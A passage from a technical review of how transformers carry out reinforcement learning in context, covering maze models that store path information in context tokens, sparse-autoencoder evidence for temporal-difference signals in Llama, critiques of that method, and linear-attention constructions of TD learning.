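An agent at D goes up to B, up to A, right to C and left to F, which is the shortest route. This takes four moves, but the model needed only two tags because the rule "otherwise go up" covers the first two moves. The rule is safe because in a tree every route out of a wrong branch goes up. In a tree with n levels, the path from the root to the goal has at most n − 1 moves, while a route between two leaves can have twice as many.

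The rule would fail in a maze with loops, where going up may be a detour. It can also be checked against the model's errors. If the model loses the tag at C, an agent there should go up rather than choose at random, because it goes up by default.

### Computation stored in context tokens

Fang and Rajan decoded these intermediate results from the context tokens, which is their main reason for saying that the model uses its memory to store computations as well as experience. Earlier sections treated context tokens mostly as records that the query token attends to, but in this model some of the computation also happens at the context tokens.

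*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest comparison. It was co-written by Victor Levoso, who proposed the project on algorithm distillation. It studies a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and has to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

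That model also works backward from the goal. The first layer copies the start of each connection into the token for its end. The final token then picks up the goal, and in each later layer an attention head finds the connection that leads to the current node and copies the node above it. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so six layers can climb five levels. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should copy the same node in both. Performance hardly changed for paths of up to five steps.

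For longer paths, the model uses commas and other tokens that carry no needed information as working memory. These tokens store pieces of path, which the final token later joins to its own. A probe decoded these pieces with an F1 score of about 93%. (F1 combines the share of predicted connections that are correct with the share of correct connections that the probe finds.) The researchers also replaced the activations at these tokens after layer 4 with ones from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four steps, a very small effect for five and a large effect beyond that. Their explanation had predicted almost exactly this pattern, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for it than the probe alone.

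In Brinkmann and colleagues' prompts, the goal comes after the list of connections, so the tokens in the list can only store pieces of path that might turn out to be useful. An episode history, however, includes the reward, so any token after the reward can store results about the actual goal.

Earlier tokens cannot hold the tag because they come before the reward. In the three-level maze, the model therefore has to store the tag for the agent's first walk from A to C at the rewarded transition or a later token. If the agent walks from A to C again, the token for that second walk can hold the tag.

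The number of layers also limits how much of a path a context token can store. In the last layer of a three-layer model, the query token attends to context tokens that have been through two layers. If each layer joins two stored pieces of path, a token can hold two transitions after the first layer and four after the second. If each layer adds only one transition, a token can hold three after the second. In deeper mazes, a head would have to join several pieces at once, or the query token would have to continue the chain itself.

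A researcher could test the tags directly with two matched histories. In both, the agent visits F and G and then wanders through the upper part of the maze, but it is rewarded only at F in one and only at G in the other. The later transitions are the same, so any difference in the activations at those tokens must have come from the reward. The researcher could take these later activations after layer 2 from the history with the reward at G and put them into the one with the reward at F. If an agent at C now turns right, the model was using results stored at those tokens. If it still turns left, the model probably reads the answer from the rewarded transition, and the tags on later tokens may be a by-product.

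### Whether this counts as planning

The conclusion that the model is neither model-free nor model-based depends on what "model-based" means. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) uses the definition common in neuroscience, in which a model-free system stores the values of actions, while a model-based system learns how the environment works and evaluates actions by looking ahead when it makes a decision. By that definition the tree model is not model-based, because it does most of its computation before it receives the query.

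But an agent can also plan before it has to make a decision. In Dyna, a long-established method, the agent uses a learned model of the environment to generate imagined experience, then updates its estimates from it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later model in which a recurrent network does something similar through its internal dynamics, without changing its weights. The tree model comes close to planning in advance when it joins "A, right, C" to "C, left, F", because it uses knowledge of where one action leads to work out the use of another. It stores a set of actions for one goal, which it can then look up quickly.

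Fang and Rajan's evidence against planning mostly concerns what the query token retrieves. It can rule out a long simulation at that point, but a model that had finished planning before then wouldn't need to read every transition on the route either. The grid model is a less clear case because it has something like a map of the environment, but it computes an angle without considering what would happen after each move.

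Earlier claims about planning in networks that learn in context were based on behaviour. *Learning to reinforcement learn* trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. In the standard task, the first choice usually leads to one of two second-stage states and occasionally to the other, and the reward depends on the second stage. When a choice leads to the unlikely state and a reward follows, a simple model-free learner repeats the choice because it was rewarded. A model-based learner switches, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to that state. The network behaved like the model-based learner, even though a model-free algorithm had trained its weights.

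*Been There, Done That* (2018) extended the task to an agent with a separate memory for past episodes. A cue at the second stage indicated which earlier episode was relevant, so the agent could combine a specific memory with its knowledge of where each choice led. The agent learned to do this and also used strategies that build up gradually over many trials.

Neither result requires look-ahead. A network could remember which second-stage state recently gave a reward and use a fixed rule stored in its weights to pick the first choice that usually leads there. It would behave like a planner in this task without simulating anything. Shortcuts in the grid could also arise without look-ahead, so the angle rule is a useful alternative to consider. Fang and Rajan went further than these studies by asking what the network computes and where, but they reached the more cautious label partly because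 they used the narrower definition.

Moving the reward late in the history could help distinguish a model that relies on stored results from one that plans afresh. Suppose F is the goal for most of a long history, but the last two transitions show that F now gives no reward and G gives a reward of 1. The earlier context tokens still hold tags for F, because later information cannot alter them. A model that plans afresh from the latest rewards should switch to G at once. One that relies on stored tags might keep going to F, and do so more often when the older part of the history contains more visits to the tagged path. The training data would have to include goals that move, since otherwise the model might fail just because the situation is new to it.

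### Seeds, offline data and scale

Fang and Rajan analyzed the best-performing training run, which is a sensible way to find a model worth explaining. But training with a different random seed could produce a different algorithm, and the best run may be atypical. A stronger study would repeat the main tests on every run that solved the task and report how many show the tags or the angle.

The context also consists of offline data, meaning transitions collected beforehand by something other than the model. The model never had to find the reward before learning from it, so the study provides little evidence about exploration, which a distilled model in Dark Room has to do first. Training with optimal actions as labels also favored finding the shortest route, which distillation may not do.

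The choice of training data can change the algorithm a model learns even when the maze stays the same. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 models on 4 by 4 grids with random names for the squares. One model predicted the next steps of random walks. Another was trained to output the shortest path between two squares, given a walk through all 16. In the first model, probes decoded the coordinates of each square with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8. The researchers then set the activations of all past direction tokens ("north", "east" and so on) to zero before a given layer, and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, because by then the model had moved the information into other tokens.

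The shortest-path model showed no such switch and depended on the direction tokens throughout its 12 layers. Further training on random walks helped it generalize, but the dependence remained. By contrast, Fang and Rajan's grid model, which also learned to give optimal actions, seems to form a shared map. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their token formats, model sizes and training tasks all differ, but they suggest that learning to navigate doesn't always produce a map.

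Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the random-walk model's strategy changed with the length of its context. The model was always right after two or three steps, when it strongly favoured reversing its last move. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30. Testing at only one context length would have missed this change. Fang and Rajan's two algorithms might likewise describe the model well after a long exploration but badly after a short one.

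No independent replication of the maze analysis appears to have been published as of October 2026. Work on decision-pretrained transformers has continued, for example in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), but that study uses bandits, which have no route to find. The most useful replication would train a distilled model and a decision-pretrained one on small mazes, then check whether both store the path to the reward in the tokens that follow it.

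## Sparse autoencoders and temporal-difference signals in language models

Fang and Rajan's probes gave little support for stored values in their maze model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They report that some of these features track the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between what a step turned out to be worth and the earlier estimate. When they switched such features off, Llama got worse at learning from the rewards in its prompt.

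### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in the residual stream usually has no clear meaning of its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation h,

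z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and training sets E, b, D and c. A feature is one column dⱼ of the matrix D, and zⱼ measures how strongly it is present. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2, which incurs a smaller penalty. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

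A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not include rewards or values, so researchers have to work out after training what each feature represents, either by looking at the inputs that activate it or by comparing its activation strength with a variable they have calculated.

### Llama on a two-step task

In Demircan and colleagues' version of the Two-Step Task, Llama chooses Left or Right and sees an apple or an orange, then chooses Left or Right again and receives points. The first choice never earns points, and each choice has a fixed result. There were 100 experiments of 30 episodes each. The choices were random for the first seven episodes, to give Llama some experience, and Llama made them after that. Llama 3 70B did much better than chance and often found the best route, while Llama 3 8B stayed near chance.

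They then fitted simple learning rules to Llama's choices. Q-learning fit best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A myopic version that counts only immediate rewards scored 2,864, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). A rule that repeats the most frequent past action scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. This rule was a weak baseline, because any repetition rule with an adjustable strength could match guessing if that strength were set to 0.

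Q-learning's advantage over the myopic version is also smaller than the difference of 135 suggests. Both versions should learn the second choice in the same way, since no state follows it, so the difference must come mostly from the first choice. Llama made 2,300 first choices itself. If the fit covers only those, Q-learning gave Llama's actual choice a probability of about 0.53 on average, compared with 0.50 for the myopic version, which predicts first choices at chance.

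Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's residual stream at the token just before each action. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers, using 18,000 activations and allowing up to 16,384 features. The data included runs in which the rewards or the results of moves changed partway through, which should produce large TD errors. The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58.

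Before each choice, they then replaced the activation in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction without this feature. Llama earned significantly less and behaved less like a Q-learner. As a control, they instead left out the feature that had the lowest correlation with the TD error in the same block, and Llama's behaviour fitted Q-learning no worse than before.

### A grid and a graph without rewards

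In the second task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents in a 5 by 5 grid and predicted their next moves, rather than acting itself. The agents lost a point on every step except the one that reached the goal, which earned a point. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew. Randomising the rewards made its predictions worse, and removing the rewards made later predictions worse, so Llama was doing more than copying a sequence of moves.

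A reviewer suggested that Llama might just look up what the agent did in its best episode. In the 5 by 5 grid, this rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's. Demircan and colleagues then tried a 7 by 7 grid in which each episode started on a random square. The look-up rule stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. This rules out copying from the best episode, but a rule that copies successful moves from every past episode would cover many more squares.

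The third task had no rewards at all. Llama read a random walk over 15 words, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Here the researchers looked for the successor representation, a table M(s, s′) of the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ from s. TD learning can build this table too, with the error

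δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where s′ is the next state and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The best correlation was 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with a simple table of transition probabilities.

| Task | Correlation with TD error | Features switched off | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Step | 0.58 | One, in block 34 | Lower returns, less like Q-learning | No less like Q-learning |
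| 5 by 5 grid | At least 0.75 | Four, from block 40 onwards | Worse predictions | Very small change |
| Word graph | 0.60 | One, in block 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% | None reported |

### What the correlations support

Demircan and colleagues' 80 autoencoders had 16,384 features each, or 1.3 million in total, but only a few dozen features per block ever varied, so the number they could meaningfully compare with the TD error was probably around 2,000. The best of 2,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.03 by chance if all 18,000 activations were independent, and about 0.2 if each 60-choice run counted as a single observation. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.58. It would still be safer to choose the feature on one set of runs and measure its correlation on another, as *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same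 Features?* (2026) does when it selects features.

The more serious problem is that other variables also correlate with the TD error. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the TD error share about a third of their variance (0.58² = 0.34). In a hypothetical run where an agent makes the same two moves for ten episodes and earns 8 points each time, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and all estimates starting at 0, the latest reward alone has a correlation of 0.77 with the TD error.

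Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, partly because this matched Llama's activations well. Averaging removes most of the alternation between rewarded and unrewarded moves. In the invented run, however, the average declines so steadily that its correlation with the episode number is −0.98, so a feature that fades as the prompt gets longer would look like a TD error. The runs with sudden changes help distinguish the two, because the TD error jumps partway through, but the researchers report no direct comparison with the latest reward or the episode number.

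A feature that tracks surprise, the absolute size of the TD error, could also be mistaken for one that tracks the TD error itself. In the standard Two-Step Task, if estimates start at 0 and rewards are never negative, the estimates only approach their targets from below. The TD error is then never negative, so it equals surprise. The two differ only when something gets worse. For example, if the estimate for an action is 6 and its reward drops from 8 to 2, the TD error is −4 but the surprise is 4. Plots of six runs show the feature following the TD error through such changes, but Demircan and colleagues do not report the feature's correlation with surprise for this task.

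On the word graph, surprise had a best correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the TD error. But this surprise signal comes from transition probabilities and involves no rewards. Also, M starts at 0 everywhere on the graph, so the TD error is initially just 1ₛ, and a feature that recognises one word would already match part of it.

The successor representation also has a simpler explanation. Each word has four neighbours and the walk is random, so it looks the same forwards and backwards. Past visits, weighted by recency, therefore give the same numbers on average as discounted future visits. An attention head that attends more to recent tokens could approximate the successor representation without computing a TD error, much as previous-token heads can produce a map.

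Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave similar correlations, so the finding is not specific to Llama. But both did worse than Llama on the Two-Step Task, so a model can apparently have a feature that resembles a TD error without learning well from rewards.

### What switching a feature off shows

A reconstruction is never perfect, and replacing an activation with one discards the difference h − ĥ, which may contain information that the model needs. Demircan and colleagues' control largely answers this worry for the first two tasks, because the control runs used reconstructions too and changed little. On the graph, some of the loss in accuracy could come from the reconstruction itself. A researcher can avoid the problem by subtracting only the chosen feature and leaving everything else in place:

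h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ

The control does not settle whether the TD feature matters because it carries a TD error. The control feature, the one least correlated with the TD error, might also be weak or rarely active, in which case removing it would do little anyway. A better control would be a feature that is as strong and active as the TD feature but tracks a related variable, such as the latest reward. Each feature probably also carried a mixture of information, because only a few dozen features had to reconstruct each block's activations.

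Setting the feature to 0 is also ambiguous. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a single feature can track both positive and negative TD errors only if its activation is positive when the error is 0. Suppose its activation is 3 when there is no error and 1 when there is a large negative error. Setting it to 0 would then signal an even more negative error to later layers. Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the feature by −10, after which later blocks matched Q-values and TD errors less well. This pushes the activation far outside its normal range, so I give this result less weight than the result of setting the feature to 0.

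A TD error is supposed to change later estimates, but these interventions took place just before Llama picked an action, where they could disturb the choice directly. A more specific test would increase the feature's activation while Llama processes the outcome of "Left" in the orange state. If the feature drives learning, Llama should pick "Left" more often the next time an orange appears, and its choices after an apple should hardly change.

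### Exploration in a crafting game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the same approach to study exploration. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations work. In 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average, compared with 25 for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for GPT-4o and 177 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

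Pan and colleagues compared two reasons for choosing an element. Uncertainty is high for elements that the player has seldom used:

U = √( log T / (n + 1) )

where T is the number of trials so far and n the number of times the player has chosen the element. Empowerment is high for elements that open up many further combinations. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. People used both, but the language models other than o1 mostly followed uncertainty.

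In Llama 3.1 70B, the feature most correlated with uncertainty was in layer 2 (r = 0.73), and the feature most correlated with empowerment was in layer 72 of 80 (r = 0.55). The feature with the largest weight for predicting the model's choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed empowerment. However, the size of a feature's weight depends on the feature's scale. Also, if the model always favoured certain elements, a researcher could predict its choices from layer 1 because that layer encodes which element is which.

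Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's already small use of empowerment. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most trials invalid, leaving too few to measure the model's strategy. This suggests that the change damaged the model's reading of the prompt, so it is weak evidence about exploration. Strengthening the features did not help. In the 8-billion-parameter version, uncertainty peaked in layer 7, choices in layer 15 and empowerment in layer 22, and removing the empowerment feature had little effect. The researchers report no control in which they removed unrelated features.

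The order of the layers is still consistent with the strong results of reasoning models such as the open model DeepSeek-R1, which came close to human performance. A model that writes out its reasoning can pass a result from a late layer back to the first layer through the words it has written. Pan and colleagues could not examine o1's internals to test this.

### Value signals in single neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for similar signals without an autoencoder. It defines value as the probability that a model will reach the correct answer if it continues from its current point in a solution. The rewards never appear in the prompt, so this is not in-context reinforcement learning, but the method could transfer to it.

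Xu and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict value and found that fewer than 1% of a layer's coordinates were enough. When they set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing random coordinates instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2 barely affected factual recall. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. Long calculations may also be more fragile than one-line answers, which would explain the difference between maths and recall without any role for value.

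Their "dopamine neurons" follow the TD error from one paragraph of a solution to the next. To calculate the true error, they had the model complete the solution several times from each paragraph break and counted the correct answers. They kept only errors larger than 0.3 in magnitude, so the results don't cover smaller ones. The same sampling would be useful in Dark Room, where a researcher could let the model finish an episode many times from each step and average the returns. This gives the value of the model's own policy without assuming that it learns like a Q-learner with a particular α.

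### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal variables nobody thought to look for, because they need only activations and not the labelled examples a probe requires. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came across a feature that responded to ungrammatical text, and used it to find sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. They later found that an ordinary probe could identify the same errors.

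Their main experiment compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They expected autoencoder features to help most in difficult conditions, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. They found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French equivalent.

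Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can make autoencoders look better than they are. When probes could use only the last token, autoencoder features beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the features draw on every token raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. They do not reject autoencoders altogether, and they call for tests on small models whose true features are known.

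Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover 3,200 known features from artificial activations. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability. A good reconstruction and a plausible description of a feature are therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

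Correlation is also a poor guide to which features affect behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by FDFI, a recent method for scoring how important each feature is, barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues recommend ranking features by their estimated effect on the output, which for removing feature j is roughly

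−zⱼ (dⱼ · ∇F)

where F is the output of interest and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the activation. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, this estimate gave the correct direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from probes did so in only 17–35%. Demircan and colleagues picked their features by correlation, so other features may have mattered more to Llama's choices.

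### Adapting the method to a small model

Training data for a sparse autoencoder is easy to produce when the model studied is small and trained on episode histories. In Laskin and colleagues' standard model, the residual stream has 64 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 1,024 features needs about 130,000 weights. A million activations would require 12,500 histories of 80 transitions each. By comparison, each of Demircan and colleagues' Two-Step autoencoders had about 268 million weights, more than the 147 million numbers in its training data. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens.

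The amount of data needed depends on how rare the relevant events are. Suppose 1% of the transitions in early Dark Room histories carry a reward. A sample of 18,000 transitions would contain 180 rewards, or about two for each possible goal square, and an autoencoder would probably not learn features specific to one goal. A million transitions would give over 120 rewards per goal. Researchers can also oversample rewarded transitions, as long as they measure the final results on ordinary histories.

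The sample should also cover every stage of learning. Early histories contain few rewards, while in late ones the agent mostly stays at the goal and its TD errors are close to 0. The researcher should train one autoencoder on all stages together, because feature numbers don't correspond across separately trained autoencoders. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activations this way to compare checkpoints of a language model during reinforcement-learning training, rather than to study learning in context.

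A TD error depends on the reward and the next state, so it cannot appear before the model has read both. If each token holds the previous action, its reward and the current state, the error for an action can appear at the next token. If states, actions and rewards are separate tokens, the error can appear only from the next state's token onwards. The query token is a better place to look for Q-values or a belief about the goal. Training one autoencoder on different kinds of token may waste features on distinguishing them. Feature activations cannot be negative, so the researcher should also look for a pair of features, one for better-than-expected outcomes and one for worse.

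*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder recipe for control policies, which labels each activation by episode and time step, scales it to a standard length and uses TopK. The scaling would discard any information in the activation's length, though Laskin and colleagues' model already normalises its residual stream. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes giving every feature its own timescale, because standard autoencoders treat each token independently of earlier ones. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains some features to stay similar on neighbouring tokens. Either method could suit episode histories, where the goal's location should persist for many steps but a TD error should last only briefly.

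A probe with the usual controls is enough for a variable the researcher can already calculate, such as the last rewarded square or a Q-value, and it avoids a search through a thousand features. An autoencoder is more useful when those variables fail to explain the model's actions. The researcher can then rank the autoencoder's features by their estimated effect on the difference between two action scores, remove the top ones as the model processes matched histories, and compare the results with those from an autoencoder with random feature directions.

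## Deriving the learning algorithm from the weights

Researchers can also work out which weights would make a transformer carry out a known algorithm, then compare them with the weights that training produces. This has worked for temporal-difference (TD) learning in small, simplified transformers, where the comparison covers almost every weight. This approach can support the claims that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, and that a particular model uses them, but a proof of the first claim is no evidence for the other two.

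### Gradient descent on examples in the context

The approach comes from supervised learning, where the context holds inputs xᵢ with their correct outputs yᵢ, followed by a new input x. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues argued that linear attention can fit a linear model to such examples by gradient descent. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the weight on each token is the product of a query and a key and can be negative. Akyürek and colleagues studied the same question in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2023).

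The basic idea takes two lines of algebra. Suppose that the linear model predicts w · x and starts with w = 0. One gradient step on the squared error, with step size α, gives

w = α Σ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

w · x = α Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The right-hand side is a linear attention head with query x, keys xᵢ and values yᵢ. For example, if the context shows that 1 maps to 2 and 2 maps to 4, and α = 0.1, then for the input 3 the head outputs 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, which is half the correct answer of 6. If the layer also replaces each yᵢ with its remaining error (1 and 2), a second layer adds 1.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5.

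Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, consider the question largely settled for supervised learning, where trained transformers can carry out versions of gradient descent and least squares. Shen and others have objected that this may not describe pretrained language models, which use softmax attention and learn from ordinary text rather than thousands of small regression problems.

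### How linear attention performs a TD update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to policy evaluation, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. Their model therefore outputs a value, not an action. Each state s has a list of d numerical features, φ(s), and its estimated value is w · φ(s), where w is a vector of weights.

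The input is a matrix in which each column is one token:

| Row | Transition 1 | … | Transition n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the current state | φ₀ | … | φₙ₋₁ | φ(s) |
| Discounted features of the next state | γφ₁ | … | γφₙ | 0 |
| Reward | R₁ | … | Rₙ | 0 |

If Z is this matrix, each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

Here ZᵀQZ contains the attention score for every pair of tokens, P determines what the head copies, and M prevents tokens from reading the query token. In the construction, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, so the layer reads and changes only the bottom row. Q has two nonzero blocks. One compares current states with each other and has −α on its diagonal. The other compares a current state with a next state and has α on its diagonal.

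Let yⱼ be the bottom entry of token j, and let φⱼ and φ′ⱼ be the features of the states before and after that transition. Multiplying out the matrices gives

yⱼ ← yⱼ + (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ · (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)

A batch TD update, which averages over all the transitions at once, changes w by

(α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ

where δᵢ = Rᵢ + γw · φ′ᵢ − w · φᵢ is the TD error of transition i. At the start w = 0, so each TD error equals the reward, which is already in the bottom row. Changing w then changes each TD error by exactly the amount that the layer adds to yⱼ. So if the bottom row holds the TD errors before a layer, it holds the updated TD errors afterwards.

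The query token has no reward or next state, so its bottom entry becomes −w · φ(s). Reversing the sign gives the value estimate. The weight vector w never appears in any token. Wang and colleagues proved that a model with L such layers performs exactly L batch TD updates.

### Two states, two layers

Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B with reward 0, and from B to the end of the episode with reward 1. Let γ = 0.9. The features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for the end. Setting α = 2 cancels the division by n = 2, so the effective step size is 1.

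| Stage | Bottom entry, A to B | Bottom entry, B to end | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

In layer 1, the reward raises the value of B to 1, and the TD error at B falls to 0. Moving from A to B now looks better than expected, so that transition's TD error rises to 0.9. In layer 2, this error raises the value of A to 0.9. Both errors are then 0, so further layers don't change the values.

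The same architecture can also run other algorithms. Wang and colleagues gave weights for the residual gradient method, which adjusts the next state's value as well as the current state's. With the same step size, this method also gives V(A) = 0.9 after two layers, but V(B) falls from 1 to 0.19. Checking only V(A) would therefore not distinguish the two algorithms.

### One transition per layer

In the example, value moves back by one transition per layer. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that explains why. When each state has its own feature and the step size is adjusted for how often the agent visited each state, the estimates after ℓ updates are

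v = r + γPr + (γP)²r + … + (γP)^(ℓ−1) r

where r lists the average reward observed in each state and P (a different matrix from the one in the attention layer) holds the observed frequencies of moving between states. After three updates, the estimate for a state includes only the rewards on the next three transitions. If the only reward comes on the fifth, the state's value stays at 0 until layer 5.

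This limit depends on how the model represents states. If two states share features, updating the value of one immediately changes the value of the other, so value can spread further in a single layer. A model that writes out intermediate steps can also perform more updates than it has layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a linear transformer that repeats the batch TD update as it generates tokens.

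The construction also lets tokens read later tokens, which is a more serious problem for models of episode histories. In the example, the token for "A to B" gets its 0.9 from the token for "B to end", which comes after it. A causal transformer, such as the algorithm-distillation model of Laskin and colleagues, does not allow this. With the same weights, the bottom entry for "A to B" and V(A) would both stay at 0, no matter how many layers the model had. As with the tags in tree mazes, V(A) could rise only if the agent walked from A to B again after the reward. Without that second walk, a causal model would first have to collect the transitions at a later token, which takes extra layers and different weights.

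### Whether training finds these weights

Constructing weights that implement an algorithm proves little about trained models. Lin, Bai and Mei had already found weights that make a transformer run UCB and Thompson sampling (another name for posterior sampling), but Wang and colleagues object that these weights are very complicated and that nobody has shown training can produce them.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer model that used the same P and Q in every layer. The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test in which each state leads to one of the next two. Each task had ten states, four features per state and a context of 30 transitions. Training used TD errors to improve the model's value predictions but did not constrain how the model computed them, and all 162 entries of P and Q could change.

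After 4,000 tasks, the weights closely matched the construction. The largest entries were the bottom right entry of P and the two expected diagonals of Q, and the other entries were close to zero. Before making this comparison, the researchers averaged the weights over 30 training runs and rescaled them, because multiplying P by a number and dividing Q by the same number leaves the model unchanged. They found the same pattern with two and four layers, and a noisier version on tasks based on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole.

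With one layer, training produced different weights that ignore the next state. The resulting update also counts as TD learning, but only because all value estimates start at 0. The TD errors then equal the rewards, so the single update is the same as a gradient step towards predicting the immediate reward. A one-layer model therefore can't show whether training produces TD learning or ordinary regression.

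When each layer had its own weights, the model's outputs still resembled batch TD, but the part of Q that reads the next state grew weaker in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles. For the last layer, the construction gives a simpler explanation: the query token has no next state, so that part of Q cannot affect the output and gets no training signal. A one-layer model lacks it for the same reason.

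In-context TD also did not appear when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every training task. This is a reason to doubt that a model trained on Dark Room would learn it, because only the goal changes between rooms.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, for one layer and average updates, training cannot leave a certain set of weights once it has entered. This invariant set contains the one-layer TD weights, weights that credit a reward to the state after it, and weights that are all zero. The proof does not show that training enters the set, or that it ends at the TD weights if it does. It also assumes that the features are random, symmetric around zero and independent of the rest of the task.

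A follow-up by Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, covers models with many layers. It proves that the TD weights are a global minimiser of the pretraining loss, meaning that no other weights achieve a lower loss. Other weights may achieve the same loss, and training may end at different weights. The proof also changes the input so that each token describes a state and its expected next state, calculated from the true transition probabilities, so the model does not have to learn these from experience.

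### Copying SARSA and actor-critic updates

Estimating the value of a fixed policy does not improve the policy. Liang and Lai gave a construction for SARSA, which learns the values of state-action pairs while the agent acts on them. Its error is

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, not the best one available as in Q-learning.

Each context token holds the features of one state-action pair, the discounted features of the next pair, and the reward. A final token holds the number 1 and the current weight vector w. The attention score between this token and transition i is

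rᵢ + γw · φ′ᵢ − w · φᵢ = δᵢ

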